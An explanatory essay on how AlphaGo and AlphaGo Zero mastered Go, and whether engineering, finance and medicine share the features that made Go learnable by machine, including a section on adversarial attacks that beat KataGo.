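# Would engineering, finance and medicine become easy for AI as Go did?

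## What made Go easy for AI?

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles at the board game Go, by four games to one. Google DeepMind, the London laboratory that built AlphaGo, had started its training from records of human games. A 2017 version learned Go from the rules alone and won 100 games to nil against the version that had beaten Lee. Programmers had struggled with Go for decades before that. Whether AI could master engineering, finance and medicine as quickly depends on which features of Go, and of DeepMind's method, made these results possible.

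### The game, and why programs played it badly

Two players, one with black stones and one with white, take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed, but a player who fills the last empty intersection next to a connected group of enemy stones captures the group and removes it from the board. Most rule sets forbid any move that would recreate an earlier position, because a game could otherwise repeat forever. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in succession. Each player scores one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection they enclose. White gets a few extra points for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

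In principle, a program can play any such game perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end, noting who wins, and working backwards. With about *b* legal moves per turn and games of about *d* turns, there are roughly *b* to the power *d* sequences. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts *b* at 35 and *d* at 80 for chess, and at 250 and 150 for Go. Both games have too many sequences to search to the end. In chess, programmers got round this by stopping the search after a number of moves and scoring the position with a handwritten formula, but they never found a good enough formula for Go. Counting the pieces in chess gives a rough idea of who is ahead, but in Go every stone is worth the same, and whether a group of stones survives may depend on fights that haven't started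 yet elsewhere on the board.

Programmers then tried judging a position by having the program finish the game many times with quick, half-random moves and count how often each side won. This produced weak amateur play. Monte Carlo tree search spends more of these simulated games on moves that have done well so far. Programmers combined it with rules for predicting expert moves, which brought programs to a strong amateur level. That was the state of the art in 2015, when a win against a professional still seemed at least a decade away.

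### Networks, rewards and copies of oneself

AlphaGo added neural networks to tree search. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a computer feeds in an example, compares the output with the one the trainers want, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After millions of examples, the network also gives good outputs for cases that were not among them.

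Supervised learning trains a program to match the outputs in records of what people did. In reinforcement learning, which needs no such records, the program acts and receives a reward, and training makes the actions that earned a higher reward more likely. The program's objective is the quantity it is trained to maximise, which in Go is winning. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own strength and never runs out of games.

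Language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and most current attempts to automate professional work, are also neural networks. Developers first train them to predict what comes next in large amounts of text, then train them further, partly by reinforcement learning, to answer questions and carry out tasks. They first learn from human writing, much as AlphaGo first learned from human games.

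### AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues built AlphaGo in stages. They began with a policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. They trained it to predict the human player's move in 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server. On positions held back from training, it predicted the move correctly 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. For playouts, they used a much cruder network that was right 24.2% of the time but ran about 1,500 times faster.

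Predicting a strong player's moves is a different objective from beating that player, so the team next had the policy network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. A win counted +1 and a loss −1, and training made the moves of won games more probable. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, even though Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for each move and the network did not look ahead at all.

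The last component was a value network, which takes a position and returns one number, the expected result. Nobody had managed to write such a scoring formula by hand. AlphaGo's designers first trained the network on positions from complete human games, but successive positions differ by a single stone and share one final result, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to evaluate positions. The designers then used 30 million positions, each from a separate game of self-play. Human records could not have supplied that many. The designers had started from about 150,000 human games, according to the World Economic Forum's *How can you teach a machine to think?*, a 2016 article on machine learning, so self-play produced about 200 times as many games.

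During a game, AlphaGo put these parts to work in a tree search. The root of the tree is the position on the board, and each branch is a move. The program runs thousands of simulations, each of which walks down the tree from the root, and at every position *s* along the way it takes the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √ΣN / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q(s,a) is the move's average evaluation across all simulations that have tried it. P(s,a) is the probability that the policy network gave the move before any search. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have tried the move, ΣN is the total of these counts for all moves from that position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second part of the formula is a bonus that favors moves the policy network rated highly and shrinks each time a simulation tries the move.

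For example, suppose simulations have passed through a position 100 times and *c* is 1. Move A has a prior probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average evaluation of 0.3; move B has a prior of 0.2, 4 visits and an average of 0.1. The bonus for A is 0.5 × 10 / 81, about 0.06, for a total of 0.36. The bonus for B is 0.2 × 10 / 5, or 0.4, for a total of 0.5, so the next simulation tries B despite its lower average. If B had 19 visits and the same average, its total would be 0.2 and the next simulation would try A.

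When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program evaluates the position there, giving equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a fast playout to the end of the game. It then updates every Q and N back along the path with that evaluation. As the tree grows, the policy network supplies the prior probabilities for the new moves. When time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. The human records still mattered in this search, where the network trained only to imitate people did better than the stronger one trained to win. The team presumed this was because people consider a wider range of good moves.

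AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had in its match with Garry Kasparov, but chose them better. Five months later AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's chief executive, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

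### AlphaGo Zero

The 2017 version no longer used human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network with weights θ that takes a position and returns the move probabilities **p** and the expected result *v*. The weights start out random, so the program plays random moves at first. It then repeats a loop.

It plays a game against itself, and before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations with the current network, which takes about 0.4 seconds. There are no playouts any more; the network alone evaluates positions. The visit counts at the end of the search give a new set of move probabilities, **π**, which usually favour much stronger moves than **p** did. The program picks its move from **π** and carries on until the game ends, when the rules determine the winner *z*, +1 or −1 from the point of view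 of the player to move. Training then changes the weights so as to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared gap between the result that the network predicted and the result that came about. The second adds up, over all moves, the search's probability for the move times the logarithm of the network's probability for it; with the minus sign in front, this is smallest when the network's probabilities match those of the search. The third term penalises large weights, which keeps the network from fitting accidents of particular games. (This *c* is a different constant from the one in the search rule.)

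Most of the learning comes from the second term. The network learns to give the search's answer without looking ahead. The next search starts from these better guesses and reaches better answers, which the network then learns in turn. Both **π** and *z* can be computed without a person, since **π** comes from searching with the rules and *z* comes from applying them to the final position.

Silver and colleagues trained a first version for about three days, and it played 4.9 million games against itself in that time, roughly 19 a second. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten Lee Sedol after several months of training, and after 72 hours it beat that program by 100 games to nil. A second, larger network trained for about 40 days and 29 million games, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was an intermediate program that had won all 60 of its online games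 against leading professionals.

For comparison, the team also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within its own first day of training. Imitating humans had limited how well the network could play. During training, AlphaGo Zero discovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and it later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It was surprisingly slow to learn the "ladder", a chain of captures that can run across the whole board and is one of the first things human beginners learn.

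AlphaZero came next and applied the same method to other two-player games with no hidden information. According to Hassabis, it mastered chess within hours, starting from only the rules, and beat the best specialised chess programs of the time.

### What the method had for free

Four things that this procedure relies on cost DeepMind nothing, because Go comes with them.

The rules of Go are exact. A short program can list the legal moves in any position, and players have no exceptions to learn by experience.

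The rules of Go also make a perfect simulator, a program that computes what would follow from an action. A given move in a given position always leads to the same next position. AlphaGo Zero could therefore try 1,600 continuations before each move, in millions of games, and a bad move did no harm. The simulator was as important during matches as during training. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185 with its search and 3,055 when it played the network's first choice without looking ahead, which is slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui.

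In Go, both players can see everything that bears on the outcome, either on the board or in the record of the game. A network evaluating a position therefore doesn't have to account for hidden facts, such as an opponent's cards in poker or a company's undisclosed debt in finance.

When a game of Go ends, a calculation determines the winner with certainty, so no expert has to judge the result. Human scoring rules, however, are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any final position.

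The network's layout also matched the grid of the board, and the training used the fact that a rotated or reflected position has the same value as the original. Silver and colleagues list these items as everything someone would have to replace for the program to learn another game of this kind. The result is striking because the list is so short. The same list can be used to check how closely designing a bridge, managing a portfolio or treating a patient resembles Go.

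Go's exact rules, simulator and unambiguous results had been available for decades, but they had not been enough. Two earlier programs, NeuroGo and RLGO, had also learned Go by self-play, and both stopped at a weak amateur level. The later gains came from better networks and training. When the AlphaGo Zero team trained different network designs on the same set of games, a more modern design raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Putting the search inside the training loop was also new. In 2010, the whole record of computer Go would have contradicted anyone who concluded from the game's rules, simulator and results that it must be easy for a machine.

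### Three meanings of "easy"

It helps to separate three things that people may have in mind when they call Go easy for AI.

One thing that made Go easy for AI is that a machine needs little human knowledge to learn it. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and the shape of the board. The earlier AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but it relied on 30 million positions from human play. A language model trained on textbooks and case reports also relies on human knowledge, however well it performs.

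"Easy" can also mean that progress is rapid once a working method exists. As the public saw it, Go programs went from strong amateur level to beating one of the world's best players in well under a year, after decades of slow gains. This progress was fast only in calendar time. In Dunham's *Man vs machine*, a Reuters report from January 2016, Hassabis concedes that AlphaGo needed millions of practice games, while a human expert needs thousands. Millions of games are practical when each takes a fraction of a second, but a method that needs as much practice would be no use, however strong it eventually became, if one trial took a building season or five years of following up patients.

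The remaining sense is performance beyond the best humans. Go programs have won 60 games to nil against professionals and 100 to nil against the program that beat Lee. These scores make Go seem the clearest case, though later research has made it less clear.

### Where superhuman programs lose to amateurs

KataGo is an open-source Go program, published in 2019, that learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. Many professionals use it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of copies of itself, and it could use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

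The adversary first exploited a weakness in scoring. KataGo, playing without search, would pass while some of the adversary's hopeless stones were still in its territory. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under the Tromp-Taylor rules KataGo lost the territory because of those stones, and with it the game. This weakness is arguably a technicality, and a simple ban on early passing fixed it. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games.

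The researchers then repeated the attack against the repaired program, and this time the weakness was in its play. The new adversary steers the game until KataGo has built a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting the researchers judge much stronger than any human. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 72% of 50 games at ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

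The adversary is a poor Go player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games included in *Human games*, the research team's online archive. People can also carry out the attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur, learned to do so by studying the adversary's games. He won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, according to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Wang and colleagues add that he won even after giving a KataGo program nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

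KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the program's self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions in which such a ring was forming. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against the defended program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested that defence over a longer period, along with two others, and trained new adversaries against each.

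| Defence | What a newly trained adversary achieved |
|---|---|
| Self-play from handmade ring positions (KataGo, May 2024 version) | 56% wins at 65,536 positions per move |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% wins at 65,536 positions per move |
| A different type of network, the vision transformer | 78% wins at 65,536 positions per move |

The defences helped somewhat. After the nine rounds of attack and defence, one new adversary won 81% of its games at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program learned to handle the rings it had met but still misjudged slightly different ones, which look much the same to a human player. Because the third defence also failed, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the type of network is to blame. They name self-play as a likely cause. A program that only meets opponents that play as it does may never reach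 the positions where that way of playing fails. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out a more general fault in deep learning.

This weakness hardly matters for Go itself. Nobody is known to have used the trick in the years between KataGo's release and the attack, and a professional who plays an ordinary game against KataGo will lose. But the attacks show that "superhuman" describes its average results over the positions that normal play produces, and does not guarantee good play in other positions. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading as a field where a similar failure could have dire consequences, though they grant that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. In a market, other traders can make money by finding such a weakness. Medicine has fewer adversaries of this kind, but patients with rare combinations of illnesses still appear in ordinary practice.

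### Leaving the game world

The people who built AlphaGo hoped from the start that it would lead to uses beyond games. Silver and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by hoping that AI could reach human-level performance in other seemingly intractable domains, and Dunham lists medical diagnosis among the uses the DeepMind team foresaw. In the same report, Hassabis was cautious about the win over Fan Hui, saying, "We're still talking about a game here."

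Before the match in Seoul, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a frequent critic of claims made for AI, wrote that Fan Hui ranked only 633rd in the world. Lee's defeat answered that objection but not Marcus's main point. Business Insider's *Google's Go win was a massive step forward for AI* quotes him as saying the real question was whether the technology could be "taken out of the game world and into the real world." The same article gives a reason for doubt: outside games there are no strict rules, and people must make decisions with limited information.

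Joachim Buhmann, who headed the machine learning institute at ETH Zurich, made the most precise objection. In the World Economic Forum article, he called AlphaGo a milestone in "a very limited, artificial field". He argued that intelligence means making decisions under great uncertainty and that a game removes most of that uncertainty, which fairly describes the four features that made Go easy for AI.

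Yet Buhmann, who worked on medical images, expected that hospitals would need far fewer pathologists. His group had once tried to question doctors and turn their answers into rules for a computer, but the attempt failed badly because even good doctors often cannot explain how they reach a judgement. Go programmers had the same problem when they tried to write down what makes a position good. In both fields, networks that learned from examples overcame this problem. In Go, the program could also make its own examples and use the rules of the game to score them, but Buhmann's images came with no such rules.

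## Are engineering, finance and medicine more complex than Go?

A more common objection than Buhmann's, which was about uncertainty, is that real work is more complex than a board game. Whether that is true depends on what "complex" means. It may refer to the number of situations that can arise in a problem (its state space), or to the number of possible sequences of actions from start to finish (its histories). Computer scientists use it for how quickly the work needed to solve a problem exactly grows as the problem gets bigger. Often people mean that the rules are open, so that nobody can list every action one may take or be certain what will follow. Go has an enormous number of situations and histories, and it is hard in the computer scientists' sense, but its rules are closed.

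### Positions and games

Each of the 361 intersections on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Only about 1.2% of these are legal, because every connected group of stones must touch at least one empty intersection. *Combinatorics of Go* (Tromp and Farnebäck, 2016) gives the exact number of legal positions, about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰, which is far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

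There are too many of these positions for any computer to count one at a time, so Tromp and Farnebäck's method fills the board point by point and keeps track only of the border between the filled part and the rest: the colours of the stones there, which of them are connected, and which already touch an empty point. Two partly filled boards with the same border can be completed in the same ways, so the method counts them together. A 19-line board has at most about 360 billion kinds of border, if a border and its colour-reversed version count as one. That was few enough for computers to finish the count in January 2016.

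Multiplying the number of choices at each turn gives an estimate of how many games are possible. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the choices in a typical Go position at around 250, the same figure that Silver and colleagues used. Over 150 turns, that gives 250¹⁵⁰, or about 10³⁶⁰, possible games. The same calculation for chess, with 35 choices per turn over 80 turns, gives about 10¹²³.

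The figure of 10³⁶⁰ counts Go games of ordinary length. The rules permit far longer ones, and Tromp and Farnebäck prove that the number of all possible games has more than 10⁴⁸ digits. That number is vastly larger than 10³⁶⁰, but Go is equally hard to play well whichever figure one uses.

### The same sums for professional work

An investor who picks 50 shares from a list of 500 can form 500! / (50! × 450!) portfolios, about 2 × 10⁶⁹. A doctor who records a diagnosis chooses from roughly 70,000 codes in ICD-10-CM, the catalogue that American hospitals use. *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, puts the number of shapes an average protein could take at roughly 10³⁰⁰. Chip designers place blocks of circuitry on a surface. Mirhoseini and her colleagues at Google (2021) calculate that 1,000 blocks can be placed on a grid of 1,000 cells in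 about 1,000! ways, because the first block can go in any of 1,000 cells, the next in any of the remaining 999, and so on.

| Problem | What the number counts | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a patient | Codes in ICD-10-CM | 7 × 10⁴ |
| Checkers | Positions | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Backgammon | Positions | 10²⁰ |
| Chess | Positions | Below 5 × 10⁴⁶ |
| Choosing 50 of 500 shares | Portfolios | 2 × 10⁶⁹ |
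| Go | Positions | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |
| Folding an average protein | Shapes | 10³⁰⁰ |
| Go | Games of 150 moves | 10³⁶⁰ |
| Placing 1,000 circuit blocks on 1,000 cells | Layouts | Over 10²⁵⁰⁰ |

The number of possibilities in a problem does not determine how hard it is for computers. Among checkers, backgammon, chess and Go, the games with more positions did take longer to master. Irpan (2016), in a blog post, recalls that a checkers program beat the top human player, and a backgammon program came close to the best humans, a few years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Go, which has by far the most positions, was mastered last. The pattern breaks down outside these games. Diagnosis has fewer possible answers than checkers has positions, yet computers mastered checkers first. A protein has 10¹³⁰ times as many possible shapes as Go has positions, yet AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting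 protein structure, finds a plausible one within seconds. Professional investors often fail to predict whether a share will be worth more or less in a year, although there are only two possible answers.

The number of possible games, like the number of positions, doesn't reliably predict how hard a game is for computers. Backgammon has about 10¹⁴⁴ possible games, more than chess, yet computers mastered it earlier. In 2002 Omar Syed published the rules of Arimaa, a board game with about 17,000 choices per turn, and announced a prize for the first program to defeat three top players. A program won the prize in 2015, the year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Arimaa's best players were probably easier to beat than Go's because far fewer people have studied the game, which is unrelated to the number of moves.

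The professional figures also depend heavily on how one describes the task. The 70,000 codes are only the possible answers. If a patient's record consists of 566 yes-or-no facts, there are more possible records than legal Go positions. An investor who may replace the whole portfolio every month for ten years chooses 120 times among 10⁶⁹ options, which gives about 10⁸³⁰⁰ possible histories. If an engineer divides the space for a metal part into 100 × 100 × 100 small cells, each either solid or empty, the number of possible designs is 2 to the power of one million, which has more than 300,000 digits. That is far larger than any number in the table, yet engineers routinely solve such problems with software that calculates how much each cell contributes to the part's stiffness and removes material where it contributes least.

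### How programs avoid most of the possibilities

Irpan's own counterexample is a game in which two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and a player who can't move loses. The pile can be any size, so the game has infinitely many states. But a player who faces a multiple of three always loses against good play, because the opponent can answer one stone with two, or two with one, and restore a multiple of three. Only the remainder after dividing by three matters, so the game effectively has three states. Irpan concludes that a game is hard for a computer when what it learns in one state is of little use in others. He thinks Go was harder than chess because Go has no rule of thumb as widely useful as counting the pieces is in chess.

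AlphaGo learned such regularities from examples, and its networks used them to consider fewer moves and to judge positions without playing on to the end. Suppose a trained network lets a program ignore all but five of the 250 moves. Over 150 turns, that leaves 5¹⁵⁰ games, or about 10¹⁰⁵, which is still far too many to search. If the program can also judge the position after eight moves, it has only 5⁸ sequences to look at, or 390,625, which is easy. If the board offered 2,500 moves instead of 250 and the network still picked out five good ones, the number of sequences would be the same, so the size of the full space hardly matters once the network is good enough.

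Hassabis gives the same explanation for AlphaFold, which learned what shapes are plausible from about 150,000 known structures and then had to consider only a tiny fraction of the 10³⁰⁰ possibilities. DeepMind also trained a network to look for faster ways of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The network discovered new algorithms, although according to Quanta Magazine (2022) the search offers more than 10¹² options at every step even in fairly simple cases, compared with 18 for a Rubik's Cube.

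Hassabis says that his teams at DeepMind look for problems they can describe as a massive combinatorial space, since a computer can simply search a small one. They also want a clear quantity to maximise or minimise, and either enough data or a simulator that can generate it. Professional work is more likely to lack the data or the clear objective than to have too few possibilities.

Engineering, finance and medicine also have plenty of regularity for a network to learn. A slightly thicker bracket is usually slightly stiffer and slightly heavier, and patients with similar symptoms often have the same illness. There are exceptions, such as an allergy that changes the right treatment for an otherwise typical patient. But Go may well be less regular, because a single stone can decide whether a large group of stones lives or dies.

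### What complexity theory adds

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size, *n*. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is in PSPACE if the memory needed grows no faster than a polynomial, however long the calculation takes, and in EXPTIME if the number of steps is at most 2 to the power of a polynomial. Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. A problem is "hard" for a class if one can efficiently translate every problem in the class into it, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class.

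To apply this to Go, theorists let the board grow to any size. Tromp and Farnebäck recount the main results. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved in 1980 that this generalised Go is PSPACE-hard. Three years later, Robson proved that it is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids only a move that restores the position of one move before, so no program can find perfect moves on boards of every size in polynomial time. Nobody knows the exact class under the stricter rule that forbids every earlier position, but programmers didn't need to know it to write Go programs.

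Medicine and finance resemble another standard problem, planning when part of the situation is hidden. A doctor, for instance, has to choose treatments for a disease that she can observe only through symptoms and tests. This kind of planning is PSPACE-hard. In its usual form, with a limited number of steps and an explicit list of possible states, it is also in PSPACE, so in theory it is no harder than generalised Go. This result therefore doesn't show that a doctor's work is harder than Go, although it is generous to assume that a patient's possible states can be listed.

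These classes are of little help in judging what AI can learn in practice, because they describe how the computation a problem needs grows as its size increases without limit, and real tasks have a fixed size. For the 19-line board, a program could look up the best move in one step if it had a table covering every position, but that table would be too large to store. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), an economic analysis of game-playing programs, puts humanity's total storage capacity at around 10²⁰ bytes.

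Complexity classes also describe the worst case. Working out who wins a ladder, a chain of captures that beginners learn early, is PSPACE-complete because ladders can bounce around in complicated ways on huge, specially constructed boards. In an ordinary game, though, a ladder runs diagonally across the board, and the player checks whether a stone is in its path.

Finally, the theorems are about perfect solutions, and AlphaGo only had to play better than Lee Sedol. Hassabis suspects that some problems have no practical exact solution, but he argues that networks can find approximately optimal answers to some very complex problems in polynomial time if their developers do enough computing in advance. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since an approximate answer carries no guarantee. KataGo's losses to the ring attack show what can go wrong without one. Professionals rarely find perfect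 solutions either. For example, a bracket has to hold its load at a reasonable weight and cost, but it doesn't have to be the best possible design.

### The rules of Go and the rules of work

*Structural Estimation* defines Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in only a few lines. On turn *t*, a player in position s_t chooses an action a_t from a finite set of legal moves, A(s_t). A fixed function then gives the next position, s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t). At each position, the game either continues or ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Both players always know the position.

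Engineers can sometimes put their own tasks into this form. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier report on Google's project, treats every partly finished layout as a position. The legal moves are the grid cells where the next block would not exceed a hard density limit or overlap a blocked area, and the reward is higher when the finished layout has shorter and less congested wiring. A computer can estimate wire length and congestion much faster than the power use, speed and area that the designers ultimately care about. The quality of the results is disputed, but the method had a closed list of moves and a score, as Go does.

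Most work does not come in this form. Examples include designing a bracket that holds a pump to the frame of a truck, building a spreadsheet to value a company before an acquisition, and treating a patient who arrives at hospital with chest pain.

| Task | Closed list of moves | Certain consequences | Full information | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bracket, once the specification is fixed | Yes | Nearly, by calculation | Real loads partly unknown | Weight and stress yes, service life no |
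| Acquisition model | No | No | No | Years later, and incomplete |
| Patient with chest pain | Mostly | No | No | Partly |

Designing the bracket comes closest to Go. Once somebody has fixed the material, the loads, the bolt holes and the available space, a program can calculate the stress in any shape, and the best design is the lightest one that stays within the limits. But the engineer who wrote that specification could have chosen another material, combined the bracket with a neighbouring part, or asked whether the pump was needed. The calculation also leaves out flaws in the metal and many of the forces the truck will meet on the road, so a bracket that passes every check may still crack after five years of vibration.

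An acquisition model looks exact because it consists of arithmetic. A common formula for the value of a business whose cash flow grows at a steady rate is

V = C / (r − g),

where C is next year's cash flow, r is the yearly return that the buyer requires and g is the growth rate. With a cash flow of $10 million, a required return of 8% and growth of 2%, the company is worth $167 million. If it grows at 3%, it is worth $200 million. The spreadsheet never gets the division wrong, but no rule supplies g. The seller knows things about the company that the buyer doesn't. The buyer can walk away, pay in shares instead of cash or tie part of the price to later profits, and rival bidders react to all of this. Some years on, the buyer will know how the company has done, but will never find out how it would have done without the purchase.

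The main difficulty with chest pain is hidden information. The cause may be a heart attack, a clot in the lung, a tear in the aorta, acid reflux or a strained muscle. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 such patients are having a heart attack, and that a test detects 90% of heart attacks but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the other patients. It will be positive for 90 patients with a heart attack and 90 without one, so a positive result is right only half the time. The doctor still has to choose a treatment, and a clot-dissolving drug that could save a patient with a heart attack could kill one with a torn aorta. The patient's condition also changes while the doctor thinks, whereas in Go *t* counts turns and the position stays the same until someone moves. Survival is a fairly clear result, but side effects, remaining pain and the patient's wishes also matter, and there is no scoring rule for weighing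 them.

Designing the bracket resembles playing Go only after an engineer has defined the task in a specification. Much professional skill goes into this earlier step of deciding what the problem is, which options deserve attention and what would count as success. A program may be better than any engineer at finding the lightest bracket for a given specification without being able to write the specification.

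### The AlphaGo Thesis

Some researchers expected AlphaGo's approach to extend to nearly everything people can do. *Where does AlphaGo go* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) proposed the AlphaGo Thesis: a person with limited resources can handle a decision problem if and only if a program with architecture, methods and resources similar to AlphaGo's can. The Extended AlphaGo Thesis makes the same claim for any "network-like system with sufficient numbers of adjustable parameters". Fei-Yue Wang, the first author, worked on the control of complex systems at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A press summary from the Chinese Association of Automation, *Where does AlphaGo go?*, suggests that the idea can help to manage complex engineering, economic and social problems.

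Both conjectures are modelled on the Church–Turing thesis. Under that thesis, a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can, given unlimited time and memory. The AlphaGo Thesis is a much riskier claim because it is about what is feasible with limited resources. Church and Turing also reached equivalent definitions of computability by different routes, which was a reason to trust them, whereas the AlphaGo Thesis generalised from one program that played one game.

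By writing "if and only if", Fei-Yue Wang and colleagues imply that people can handle whatever the program can. This is false if handling a problem means matching the program's results, since nobody plays Go as well as AlphaGo Zero. For the professions, the important claim is the reverse, that an AlphaGo-like program can handle whatever people can. Such a program needs legal moves to choose from, a simulator to search with and a result to learn from. A banker who assesses an acquisition has none of these and still reaches a decision. The program can't start until someone has turned the banker's job into a game, and the thesis doesn't specify who will do that or how. Language models can act without a simulator, so any success they have at professional work supports the extended thesis more than the original one.

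The paper's abstract goes further and suggests that an AlphaGo-like approach can carry out any effective procedure for hard decision problems, including NP-hard ones, which have no known polynomial-time solution. The win over Lee Sedol can't establish this, because AlphaGo played on a board of one size, and played very well but not perfectly. The paper also reports that researchers in the 1990s struggled to get even approximate solutions to NP-hard problems from neural networks.

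The extended thesis is more plausible, partly because it is a weaker claim. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can approximate almost any fixed relation between inputs and outputs, and the human brain is itself a network with adjustable connections. So some setting of the weights would probably let a network diagnose patients as well as a good doctor. But a large network doesn't guarantee that training will find that setting. The network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison had as many adjustable weights as AlphaGo Zero, and still lost to it. Fei-Yue Wang and colleagues mention just before stating the extended thesis that the methods for learning and searching must be effective, but they leave this condition out of the thesis itself, even though meeting it is most of the difficulty.

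### Can artificial systems replace experiments?

Fei-Yue Wang and colleagues concede that a society is not a Go board. They argue that a scientific solution must be testable and repeatable, but in systems that involve people, cost, law and ethics hinder experiments, and conditions never stay the same from one attempt to the next. They call this the "paradox of scientific methods". They propose experimenting instead on artificial systems, which are software models of the real ones. The model then runs alongside the real system so that each can correct the other. They present AlphaGo as an example, with its self-play games as the experiments and the match against Lee as the real system.

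AlphaGo is an unusually favourable example because its simulated board followed exactly the same rules as a real one. Fei-Yue Wang and colleagues would build a model of an economy or a city from "existing knowledge, data, experience or even intuition", any of which may be wrong. Researchers could repeat an experiment in such a model as often as they liked, but the result would still depend on the model's assumptions.

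More search can make a simulator's errors more harmful. Suppose a simulator rates 1,000 equally good plans, and its errors follow a normal distribution. On average, the plan with the highest rating will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. With ten plans, the figure is about 1.5. A program that compares millions of plans will therefore tend to choose those that the simulator overrates most. AlphaGo didn't have this problem when working out where a sequence of moves would lead, because its simulator made no errors about the rules.

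Running the model alongside the real system should expose some of these errors, but how quickly depends on how often new results come in. A factory can supply new measurements every second, while a company may make one comparable acquisition in a decade. People also change their behaviour in response to a decision. If rival bidders work out how a buyer values companies, they will bid differently, and a model fitted to their earlier bids will give the buyer wrong predictions. The paper examines only AlphaGo in any detail, so it offers no evidence that the remedy works for markets or societies. It concludes that economic and social management will "unquestionably" benefit, but also says that it may take decades to learn where the thesis leads.

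The proposal is much stronger for physical objects. Engineers have good equations for stress and heat, and they can check a simulator by breaking a real bracket. Simulation in medicine is at an earlier stage. Hassabis says he has dreamed for more than twenty years of a simulated cell realistic enough to experiment on, so that the laboratory would be needed only to confirm the results. In 2026 this was still a plan. AlphaFold 3 predicts how pairs of molecules interact, and he suggested that the next steps might be simulating a single chain of reactions and then a yeast cell.

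## Which features of a domain make it learnable by machine?

A good simulator is only one of the conditions that make a task easier to learn. Psychologists were studying several others long before AlphaGo, in research on how people become skilled, which requires many of the same conditions. Economists and AI researchers later listed the conditions for machines, and their lists mostly match what the psychologists found.

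### When experience teaches people the right lesson

In a kind learning environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links each outcome to the action or judgement behind it. In a wicked one, feedback is missing, late or misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced wicked environments in 2001 with the story of a physician in a New York hospital early in the twentieth century who was known for recognising typhoid fever in its early stages. The physician felt patients' tongues before announcing who had the disease, and he was always right because his hands carried it from one patient to the next.

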